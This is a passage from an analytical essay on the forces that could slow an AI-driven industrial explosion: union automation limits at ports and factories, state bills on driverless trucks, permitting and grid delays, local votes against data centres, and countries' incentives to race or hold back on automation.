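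The union can delay other technology but cannot refuse it. The employer and local union have 120 days to negotiate. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. An employer that persists therefore gets a binding decision, which may go against it, after about seven months plus the length of the hearing.

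An employer that ignores these rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If a dockworker costs $150,000 a year, a terminal could recover a year's fines by eliminating 25 jobs, so the fine alone would not deter a large operator. The union has a stronger deterrent in its right to withhold labour from a terminal that breaks the rules and refuses to admit it.

Much of this protection predates the new contract. The ban on equipment devoid of human interaction dates from the 2018 contract, which FreightWaves covered at the time. The new contract kept that ban and added guaranteed jobs where employers automate partially, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Lloyd's List (2025) reports that the employers gave up their own automation demands in return for new wording on technology. Fortune (2025) reports that they gained more room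 to modernise but must hire workers when they do.

The West Coast dockworkers' contract allows automation that the East Coast contract forbids. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025), an employers' document, quotes the West Coast contract's clause barring the union from interfering with "labor-saving devices" and its acceptance that robotic terminals displace workers. Since 1960 the West Coast union has repeatedly accepted machinery in exchange for pay and benefits. Both unions are in a strong position because their ports can't move, but that alone doesn't lead to a ban. Members must also want a ban more than what employers offer instead.

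### Driverless trucks and the statehouse

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have sought a ban on driverless trucks from lawmakers instead of employers. In 2023 both houses of California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, by 36 votes to 2 and 69 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* reports. Both votes were well above the two thirds needed for an override, but the legislature let the veto stand. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A third bill on autonomous vehicles passed the lower house in 2025, but the Senate shelved it that September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

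Similar bills failed in other states. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill in May 2025 that would have required a driver in some commercial vehicles. Bills also failed that year in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In 2026 the Alaska House passed a bill unanimously, but it stalled in the Senate, and an Iowa bill limited to hazardous loads died. The bills failed despite public concern, with 85% of people in a March poll for a highway-safety group saying they were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks.

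The Teamsters did better at blocking other people's bills than at passing their own. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they and allied labour groups had blocked proposals favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia. A bill has to get past two chambers and a governor, and opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. The difficulty of passing a bill helps labour where the law forbids driverless vehicles or leaves their status unclear, but it helps the industry where they are already legal.

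California had banned heavy driverless trucks for about a decade, which gave the Teamsters the advantage there until the Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban in April 2026. The union sued in August, arguing that the department should have studied the economic effects first because the rules would have an impact of over $50 million in a year. The department had estimated $5.8 million. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the union estimates about $288 million in direct costs in the first year, most of it money that truck companies would invest in California.

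If the union wins, the department may have to withdraw the rules until it has done the study. That would add to the delay already built into the rules, which require companies to test with a safety driver and cover 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could sign legislation that he vetoed.

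Meanwhile, driverless trucks are spreading elsewhere. Aurora, which develops them, plans to add 200 by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), though such plans often slip. The same article reports that in November California's regulators banned the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. Its poor safety record got driverless vehicles taken off a road, which years of union-backed bills had failed to do, but the ban applies only to Waymo and only until it fixes the problem.

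### Why a strike hurts less as the machines improve

A strike works when the stoppage costs the employer more than giving in. Dockworkers are well placed to strike because a port can't move, a ship can't wait long, and few other routes can take its cargo. Government can strengthen or weaken their bargaining power. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, an American president can ask a court to suspend a strike that threatens the country's health or safety. President Biden chose not to in 2024, and Donald Trump publicly backed the dockworkers' objections to automation before he returned to office.

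Unions also need a legal right to bargain over technology, not just pay. South Korea widened that right in March 2026, when a new law let unions strike over business decisions that affect working conditions. Where employers can buy robots without bargaining over the decision, a union may be able to negotiate only over what happens to the workers the robots replace.

Hyundai's figures allow a rough estimate of how far strikes can deter a company. Suppose Hyundai loses 20 won of profit for every 100 won of lost sales, since it also saves on parts and energy. The 2026 strikes would then have cost it about 460 billion won. Chea quotes an analyst's estimate that a worker costs 130 million won a year and a robot's upkeep 14 million. If each robot replaced one person, replacing a tenth of the union's members would save about 460 billion won a year, before the price of the robots. Equally large strikes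 every year would cancel that saving. But replacing half the members would save 2.3 trillion won a year, five times the cost of the strikes, so Hyundai would have good reason to endure them.

A union of the remaining half of workers might be unable to call strikes that cost employers as much. Any such loss of power would be gradual. If robots do everything in a plant except one essential step, the ten people who do that step can still stop production, and their employer can afford to pay them very well. But the employer can also find or train ten substitutes much more easily than a thousand. Once the plant can run unattended for 30 days, the longest run reported for FANUC's robot factory, a 60-hour strike won't interrupt production.

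Workers' political influence shrinks in the same way. The Teamsters' lawsuit is on behalf of more than 200,000 truck drivers in California, who vote, as do their families. A few thousand remote supervisors would have much less influence, unless the public still feared driverless trucks.

Workers therefore have a reason to bargain early and to ask for rules that keep them necessary. When the ILA negotiates again in 2030, its members will still be operating the cranes. Hyundai has promised its union discussions. By the time Atlas is ready for Korean plants, the Georgia plant may be able to make 200,000 more cars a year than it can now, more than three times the number lost to the 2026 strikes. Georgia doesn't make every model that Korea does, but the added capacity would give Hyundai more cars to sell during a Korean strike.

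### Do unions mainly send the robots somewhere else?

Chang told The Korea Herald that overseas factories often become testing grounds and that technologies are "already proven" when they reach domestic plants. Hyundai's union fiercely opposed the company's smart-factory systems when they were introduced under a government programme in 2014, but they now run throughout its operations, including its largest plant, in Ulsan. By this account, resistance in Korea leads companies to introduce technologies elsewhere first and delays their arrival at unionised plants, but does not prevent it.

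The choice of Georgia is weaker evidence than it looks. Hyundai announced it before the union issued its ultimatum and had other reasons for it, including Georgia's closeness to Boston Dynamics and American tariffs that favour building cars in the United States. Hyundai may have expected trouble in Korea, but it might well have started in Georgia anyway.

Chea argues that strong unions in Europe have not been much of an obstacle to humanoids. But the two trials by German carmakers that she describes took place in South Carolina and Hungary, which fits Chang's explanation at least as well. Mercedes has also tested humanoids in Berlin, so not all of the German carmakers' trials have been abroad.

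Trucks provide clearer evidence, although the limit there was a state ban rather than a union contract. Californian drivers kept their jobs for longer, but during the ban companies developed and improved driverless trucks in other states, where those drivers had no say. Fortune (2023) reports that Newsom's business office had warned that the vetoed bill would push companies out of California.

Ports are the main exception. An importer in Chicago can bring some goods in through Los Angeles instead of New York, but nobody can move a terminal out of New Jersey, and the ban has prevented its full automation since 2018. So the claim holds best for factories and vehicles, where a company can choose another site, and poorly for work tied to a particular place.

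Redirection greatly weakens unions' power to slow the growth of the whole economy. Suppose plants with three tenths of a country's capacity refuse robots forever and never expand, while the others double their output every year. After ten years, total output is 717 times today's level instead of 1,024 times. The economy is only about six months behind, because by then nearly all its factories are new. In the United States, where fewer than one manufacturing worker in ten belongs to a union, the same calculation gives a delay of under two months.

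That assumes the expanding plants can do without the ones that refuse. They could build their own foundries and gearbox factories, but building their own harbours would be harder. A union at a port, railway or power company could therefore delay an industrial explosion much more than a larger union in a car factory, as long as its members were still needed to move the goods or supply the power.

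## Who can refuse the land, power and permits?

To increase physical output, companies need sites, power lines, mines and buildings, and an authority, a court or a group of neighbours can usually refuse each of these or take years to agree. A factory also has to wait if the power company has no connection to offer, even when the company's workers aren't on strike. Binder's growth rates account for the time construction takes, but not the time needed to get permission.

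### From 168 days to 29 years

Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, not counting the preparations. The whole project took about a year and a half: Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground the following January and delivered its first cars at the end of 2019. At Grünheide, near Berlin, Tesla announced a plant in November 2019 and delivered the first cars 28 months later. It built most of that plant under provisional permits, at its own risk, and received the final permit less than three weeks before the first deliveries.

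American regulators have up to a year to decide on an air permit for a large new source of pollution once the application is complete. Construction usually takes another one to two years. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act gives authorities between 9 and 18 months to decide on permits for factories that make clean-energy equipment.

Power lines take much longer in Western countries because a line crosses many people's land. Developers began planning SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 but didn't start building it until 2023. Germany's SuedLink was due in 2022 but is now due in 2028, partly because lawmakers responded to protests by requiring underground cables. China's State Grid began building a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in 2016 and put it into service in 2019.

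Mines take even longer. S&P Global's *Mine Development Times* (2024) gives a US average of almost 29 years from discovery to production, but that figure depends on assumed start dates for mines that haven't opened. Worldwide, Manalo's *From Discovery to Delay* (2026) finds an average of 14 years for 203 mines that have opened and expects nearly 30 for 29 projects that haven't. He blames permits for much of the difference and says the longer figure is five times that of the 1990s. That comparison exaggerates the change because his sample includes only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s took at most ten years. The totals also include years spent exploring and raising money. The Swedish mining company LKAB said in 2023 that it would need 10 to 15 years to start mining a rare-earth deposit next to its existing mine at Kiruna. The EU has since told authorities to decide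 on permits for strategic mines within 27 months. Comparable averages for Chinese mines are scarce.

Equipment shortages add a delay that officials cannot waive. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) reports that permits remain the main cause of late power lines, but that buyers also wait two to three years for cables and up to four for large transformers, almost twice as long as in 2021. Daemers (2026) writes in *Europe’s Power Grid Challenge* that the big manufacturers have full order books until the end of the decade and need three to four years to build new capacity.

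### How Texas lifted half a freeze

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The same day, the grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, compared with the grid's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

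Governor Abbott's pause on grid connections seemed to exempt data centres that generated all their own power and those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. That regulator handles air pollution, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, so the second pause would have affected data centres that planned to run on their own gas turbines.

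The permit pause ended on 16 November after eight weeks, but the grid pause apparently continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, so a company could get a permit to build a data centre but not approval to switch it on. ERCOT has to report its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

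Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes new protections, as Bickerton (2026) reports in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Builders are rushing to get approvals before she takes office in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. SpaceX already has an air permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base in southern Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, which cites Politico.

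The 474 gigawatts greatly overstates what the pause held up, because companies request more connections than they will use. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it provisionally put 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluded 373 projects (302 gigawatts) from its first group study. Even 66 gigawatts is about 55 times the central estimate given earlier for the power that computers for all American manufacturing would need. A pause on data centres would therefore hold back factories mainly if AI needed far more computing than estimated, or if other buyers took nearly all the available computing.

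The pause did not apply to factories. In November, the utility commission's staff proposed a standard connection contract that would make all large new customers, including factories, pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid.

### Forty results out of 41

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. The results included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Nine of the 40 were only advisory. In Sunbury, Ohio, 79% of voters backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, which blocks a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028 (Common Dreams, *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*). One Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water.

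States have been less consistent. New York paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Maine's legislature passed a ban on permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one popular project.

The local results match the polls. In an August Heatmap survey, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Much of the anger is about electricity bills. People in Ohio also told a reporter they were worried about noise, pollution, water and secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100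 to 1, according to an opposition group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). If that is even roughly right, the spending did little to change voters' minds.

Factories have an advantage over data centres in winning local approval because they bring more jobs. An automated factory would lose that advantage and still need land, power and water, so its neighbours might object to it as they would to a data centre, and it would also bring more lorry traffic. Some new rules already apply to both. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Even a factory with thousands of workers can meet resistance. In 2024 the residents of Grünheide, Germany, voted nearly two to one against expanding the Tesla plant there. The vote was advisory, and the council later approved a smaller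 expansion.

### Waiting before and after the money is spent

A year's delay does more damage after a company has paid for a factory than before, because the steel and machines then sit idle. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes growth rates for different average waits, assuming that plants run around the clock and all output is reinvested. During construction, materials sit unused for about half the building time on average, but if a finished factory has to wait for a permit or a grid connection, everything in it sits unused for the whole delay.

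The table applies Binder's rates to four cases. The first three assume that machines arrive just before the factory opens.

| What happens to every new factory | Growth rate | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one year to build, then opens | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 900 |
| Takes two years to build, then opens | 0.60 | 1.2 years | 400 |
| Takes four years to build, then opens | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 130 |
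| Takes one year to build, then stands finished but idle for six months | 0.54 | 1.3 years | 220 |

The factory in the last row opens after 18 months, sooner than the one that takes two years to build, but the economy grows more slowly. Tesla took this risk at Grünheide when it built before it had the final permit. A Texas data centre finished during the grid pause would be in the same position.

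Waiting for a permit need not slow growth if the wait comes before the company spends any money. If a permit always takes a year, the company can apply a year before it wants to start building. The first factory opens a year late, but each later one can open on time because the company applied for its permit while building the previous one.

Applying early works only if the wait is predictable and fairly short. In an economy that doubles every year, a company that applies a year ahead must request twice the capacity it needs now. For a power line that takes ten years, planners would have to request about 1,000 times today's capacity. No regulator would approve that, and few investors would believe the forecast.

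Applying early also fills the queue with projects that may never be built, as happened in Texas. Texas law now requires companies to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and commit money before ERCOT studies a project. Under draft rules in August, a company that withdrew would have lost 80% of what remained of its deposit after costs. Such rules deter speculation but also make applying early more expensive.

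The wait may also grow. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a year and receives 100 this year, but the number it receives doubles every year. After three more years, it has a backlog of 1,100 applications, or 11 years' work. AI could help a great deal by preparing and checking most of the paperwork, but it could not make a court hear an appeal sooner or fit a year-long survey of nesting birds into a month.

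### When the answer is no

A refusal rules out a site entirely, and the damage depends on how good the next site is. Suppose each town has a one in four chance of accepting a factory and takes a year to answer. A company that asks one town at a time will need four years on average to get a yes. If it asks ten at once, it has a 94% chance that at least one will agree within the year. Companies therefore have good reason to file duplicate applications, even though the duplicates slow the queue for everyone.

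Refusals also tend to affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU reports that in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, those with permits will largely go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that sites with approvals and power are becoming more valuable because competitors will find it harder to build. This gives companies that expect opposition a second reason to apply early.

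Power lines and mines have fewer alternative locations. If a line has to cross 20 counties, each is 95% likely to agree, and no higher authority can overrule them, the chance that they all agree is only 36%. A mine has to be where the ore is. Ecuador granted an environmental licence to the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked it four months later, after protests by farmers and Indigenous groups who feared for their water.

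The Resolution copper project in Arizona, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred, has been delayed but not refused. It won a federal court case and a major federal approval in March 2026 but still needs state permits, and Manalo reports that production may slip from 2030 to the mid-2030s. If opponents blocked the mine permanently, buyers would have to find that copper elsewhere or use more aluminium.

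### Can a special zone get round all this?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China get round these obstacles by setting up special economic zones, where companies can build robot factories without the usual red tape. In such a zone, the government applies different rules from those in the rest of the country, such as lower taxes or quicker permits.

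Shenzhen is the best-known successful special zone. It had a few hundred thousand people when China created the zone in 1980 and has more than 17 million now. Few other zones have come close. Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) compared Chinese cities and found that a major zone raised a city's output by about 20%, mostly through more investment. That is a large gain for a policy, but it happens only once, and an economy that doubles every year would add more in four months. Outside China the record is weaker. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong studied 346 zones in 22 emerging countries using satellite images of night lights, and found that it was generally hard for zones to keep growing faster than the economy around them.

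Wisconsin tried something similar for a single company in 2017, when it created a special zone for Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and exempted the project from a state environmental impact statement and some wetland permits. Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs, but by 2021 it had cut its plans to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. The company doubted whether the factory would be profitable, and this was a bigger obstacle than permits.

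These examples are an imperfect guide to a robot zone. Most zones were meant to attract investors who had little reason to come, whereas investors in an industrial explosion would be desperate for sites. Ordinary zones also need workers, while a robot zone would build robots to do the work. If a zone began with 1% of a country's output and doubled its output every year while the rest of the country's stayed constant, it would overtake the rest in under seven years.

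To do that, the zone would need to contain almost a complete industrial economy. If it bought its copper, transformers and electricity from outside, it could grow only as fast as its suppliers, who would still need permits for their mines and power lines. The zone could build its own power stations and transformer factories, and a government could put it on empty land with few neighbours to object. But ore can only be mined where it occurs, which is often under land that belongs to somebody else.

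## Can one country hold back while others go ahead?

A country can refuse land for factories, require human supervisors or let its unions bargain over every robot, but it can't control what its rivals do. If they automate and it doesn't, it may fall so far behind in wealth and weapons that its leaders feel they have to follow. Binder thinks this pressure would make an industrial explosion very hard to stop once the technology existed.

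### "Someone would say yes"

Binder argues that some government would allow an automated economy, because companies could build one almost anywhere and would earn enormous profits from it. If one American state's regulations kept robots out, firms would build in another state. If the United States refused and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and any country that went ahead would be far richer within a few years.

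This has happened with driverless trucks within the United States, where companies developed them in other states while California banned them. But no one can make a rule for every country the way Congress can for all fifty states.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple example of what a country would lose by holding back. Two countries start at the same size. One reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate of 0.80 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first country's output has grown about fivefold (e^1.6 = 4.95) and the second's has slightly more than doubled (e^0.8 = 2.23), so the second makes 45% as much as the first.

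Over two years, people in the second country consume goods worth about one and a half times their country's original yearly output, while people in the first consume nothing. If the first country then starts consuming half of what it makes, its people catch up in total consumption after another 11 months. Nobody could live on nothing for two years, but any country that could grow this fast would face a milder version of the same choice.

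Restraint can take other forms, and some set a country back much less. The table compares a restrained country with a rival that starts at the same size and grows at 0.80 throughout.

| What the restrained country does | Its output after two years, compared with the rival's | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts six months late, then grows at 0.80 | 67% | 67% |
| Grows at 0.75 because of extra safety reviews | 90% | 61% |
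| Reinvests half its output | 45% | 2% |
| Refuses automation and doesn't grow | 20% | 0.03% |

A country that refused automation would be under great pressure within two years. A country that only reviewed its factories more carefully would still have 90% of its rival's output, and might think the extra safety was worth the lost production. The argument that restraint is unstable is therefore much stronger for countries that refuse automation than for those that adopt it cautiously.

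The gap would widen faster if growth sped up as economies became larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson uses a model in which a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. If one country produced twice as much as another, and the smaller one was initially growing at a rate of 40% a year, the larger one would produce six times as much as the smaller after one year.

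Davidson then gives reasons to doubt this. Countries that trade tend to grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. Countries that are behind can also copy inventions instead of making their own. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, and says an American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories. He tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. If he is right, a country that held back for a few years could later buy or copy the best designs, though it would still have to build the factories.

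### A dilemma that depends on the scores

Two countries can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with country A's rank first.

| | B holds back | B builds fast |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each score one point more by building fast, whatever the other does. So both build fast and score 2, though each would score 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

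But the scores could easily be different, partly because leaders may not see the benefit of building fast soon enough to care about it. Binder expects output to take several years to double and prices of physical goods to rise at first, so a president facing an election in two years might see mostly angry voters. Generals would probably be more eager to build fast. Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap physical labour would make possible.

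The dilemma also disappears if other countries can punish the one that goes ahead. Suppose trade sanctions would take two points from a country that builds alone. Building alone then scores 2 instead of 4, and each country does best by holding back as long as the other does. Sanctions could be that severe, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that briefly cuts output everywhere to a third. He adds that the leading country might accept such a loss if its economy would soon recover and dominate the others.

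Punishment works only if it comes early. A country that grew secretly at 0.80 a year while its rival stood still would be about 1.5 times the rival's size after six months and five times its size after two years. If the rival then started growing at the same rate, that lead would never shrink. A large build-out is hard to hide, since satellites can photograph new mines, power stations and factories. But satellites can't show how much of the work inside is done by AI, so an agreement that limited automation itself would need inspectors.

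Finally, both countries have to want to be ahead. A government that mainly fears being dominated would rank mutual restraint first and building alone second. Two such governments would race only because they didn't trust each other, and inspections might be enough to stop them. If one government wanted to dominate, the other would only learn from inspections how far behind it was.

Restraint becomes harder to maintain as more countries become able to automate production. Binder expects that a country with few people but an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without one, so small, rich countries would have a new reason to build such a base. If 20 countries had the means, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back for ten years, the chance that all of them would hold back would be about 12%.

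### Would authoritarian states build faster?

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes "might have a structural advantage" in an industrial explosion, and whether such regimes could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

According to *Playing the long game*, on the political science blog The Loop, it is easier for an autocracy than for a democracy to build a giant dam that displaces millions of people, or to ban popular consumer goods so that people save more. In a rapid build-out, the first power would overcome local refusals like those American data centres met in November, and the second would raise the share of output that goes into new factories.

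A higher savings rate could make up for a late start. Suppose a democracy develops AGI two years before an autocracy of the same size and reinvests half its output, while the autocracy reinvests 80%. With the maximum growth rate in Binder's example, the democracy grows at 0.40 a year and the autocracy at 0.64. The autocracy catches up a little over three years after developing AGI itself. Ten years after the democracy developed AGI, the autocracy produces three times as much.

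Rulers might also have more to gain from automation than voters do. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Binder warns that automation would remove that need and could "make every state a petrostate". An autocrat might welcome this, but voters in a democracy would have good reason to resist it.

The historical record doesn't clearly favour autocracies, however. A study co-authored by economist Daron Acemoglu found that countries that became democratic had 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise (Dizikes 2019). The Loop also argues that democracy is better for growth over the long run, though it concedes that autocracies dominate lists of the fastest-growing countries over a decade. Autocracies are usually poorer, which leaves them more room to grow quickly.

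Acemoglu's result is weak evidence about an automated economy. Democracies tend to invest more in their people's health and education, and this investment would matter less if people no longer did the work. A 20% gain would also equal only about three months of growth in an economy that doubled every year.

A better objection is that autocracies take bigger gambles. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) used data on more than 180 political systems, going back to 1789, and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Rulers who can force through a good plan can also force through a terrible one. In 1958 Mao Zedong ordered a rapid expansion of Chinese steelmaking as part of the Great Leap Forward, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

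The savings advantage might also be small. If new factories paid for themselves in a year or two, investors in a democracy would want to reinvest most of their profits without anyone forcing them. And democracies can direct industry when they are frightened enough, as the United States did in 1942.

### Chips from a few firms, magnets from China

Binder's claim that someone would say yes assumes that anyone who wanted to automate could get the equipment. Today a few suppliers could withhold it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. China makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in robot motors, and it also makes many other robot parts.

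Export controls in one country can quickly cause shortages in others. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, Ford had to stop a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls were affecting Tesla's Optimus robots.

The United States and its allies control the chips and China controls the magnets, so each side could slow the other's build-out. If they agreed to hold back, they could also deny chips and magnets to everyone else. That would answer Binder's point about having to restrain every other country, at least until some of those countries made their own.

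Governments currently use export controls mainly to get ahead. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, suppliers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

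Anthropic argues that chip controls meant to preserve a lead could also make restraint easier. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens its controls and keeps its advantage, which gives safety talks with China the best chance of success. In the other, Chinese companies catch up with American ones or overtake them. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument is plausible, because a country that is far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. It is also plausible that controls would make restraint harder, since a country that has lost access to chips may trust its rival less.

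Chip controls would have to be very tight to stop a country from handing its factory work to AI, because by the central estimate given earlier, replacing every American factory worker would take only a small share of the world's AI chips. A country could smuggle or stockpile much of that amount. The controls would be much more effective if AI needed ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

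These restrictions also give their targets a reason to build substitutes. China is spending heavily on its own chipmaking machines, and the US government has invested in American magnet production. These chokepoints could probably delay an unwilling country by several years, which is a long time in an economy that doubles every year, but they can't hold it back forever.

### Italy's reactors and Europe's maize

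Countries have given up profitable technologies before. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. France went on to get about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants and sold some of it to Italy. Italians still voted against a return to nuclear power in 2011, by more than nine to one. Their government did not begin preparing a return until 2025, 35 years after the last reactors shut.

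The European Union has resisted genetically modified crops almost as stubbornly. It stopped approving new ones for several years from the late 1990s. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. They are giving up substantial profits. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants, which suggests that the resistance is weakening after a quarter of a century.

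Both refusals lasted partly because they cost little. Farming makes up a little over 1% of the EU's economy, so even a 22% increase in all its harvests would add only about 0.3% to GDP. That gain would come only once, because modified maize can't be used to build more farms, whereas the gap between Binder's two countries grows every year. Europeans also didn't fear that the maize would give the United States a military advantage.

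Europeans also import things they refuse to produce. They buy millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya a year to feed their animals, and Italians import French nuclear power. A country that refused robots could import cheap goods made by robots elsewhere, as long as it had something to sell in return, such as minerals, tourism or land. Its people might live well while its share of world output shrank. They could hold back for a long time if they cared more about their comfort than their country's rank and no stronger country threatened them.

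Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they affect the balance of power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Many others could have built them and didn't, because inspectors watched their reactors, suppliers restricted the necessary equipment, and allies promised to protect them. This is the best evidence that states can go without something of great military value. But five countries kept their weapons under the treaty in which others agreed not to build any, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. The temptation to build automated factories would also be greater, because they make a profit and stored bombs don't.

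### Is the race worth winning?

The White House treats AI as a race that the United States has to win. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that America started the race and "is going to win it". AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies and their allies have used the idea of a race with China mainly to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. But companies can exploit a real race, so their motives don't show that the race is imaginary.

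In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that deregulation won't give a country a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also rejects the claim that deregulation speeds up innovation, because clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Nor, in Abiri's view, does deregulation make a country safer, because it lets dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, including the country's enemies.

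Abiri's first argument is about AI, and it is much weaker when applied to factories. A competitor can copy a model's abilities in months, but it has to build its own steelworks. A two-year lead in factories could therefore last much longer than one in software, unless the follower grew faster.

His second argument applies better, because clear rules can make later factories quicker to approve and cheaper to insure. Some rules, such as a fixed ratio of supervisors to robots, would still cost more than they saved. The third argument depends on how dangerous unattended production turns out to be. If a faulty AI could damage thousands of plants at once, a country that raced ahead without safeguards might lose more output than it gained.

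The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and finds that only money and physics limit them. When he published his paper in June, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have since begun to talk.

### From "We Must Pace the Frontier" to Shenzhen

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The companies'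 commitments fit the prisoner's dilemma, since a developer can admit evaluators even if its rivals don't, but would lose ground if it alone slowed down.

Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

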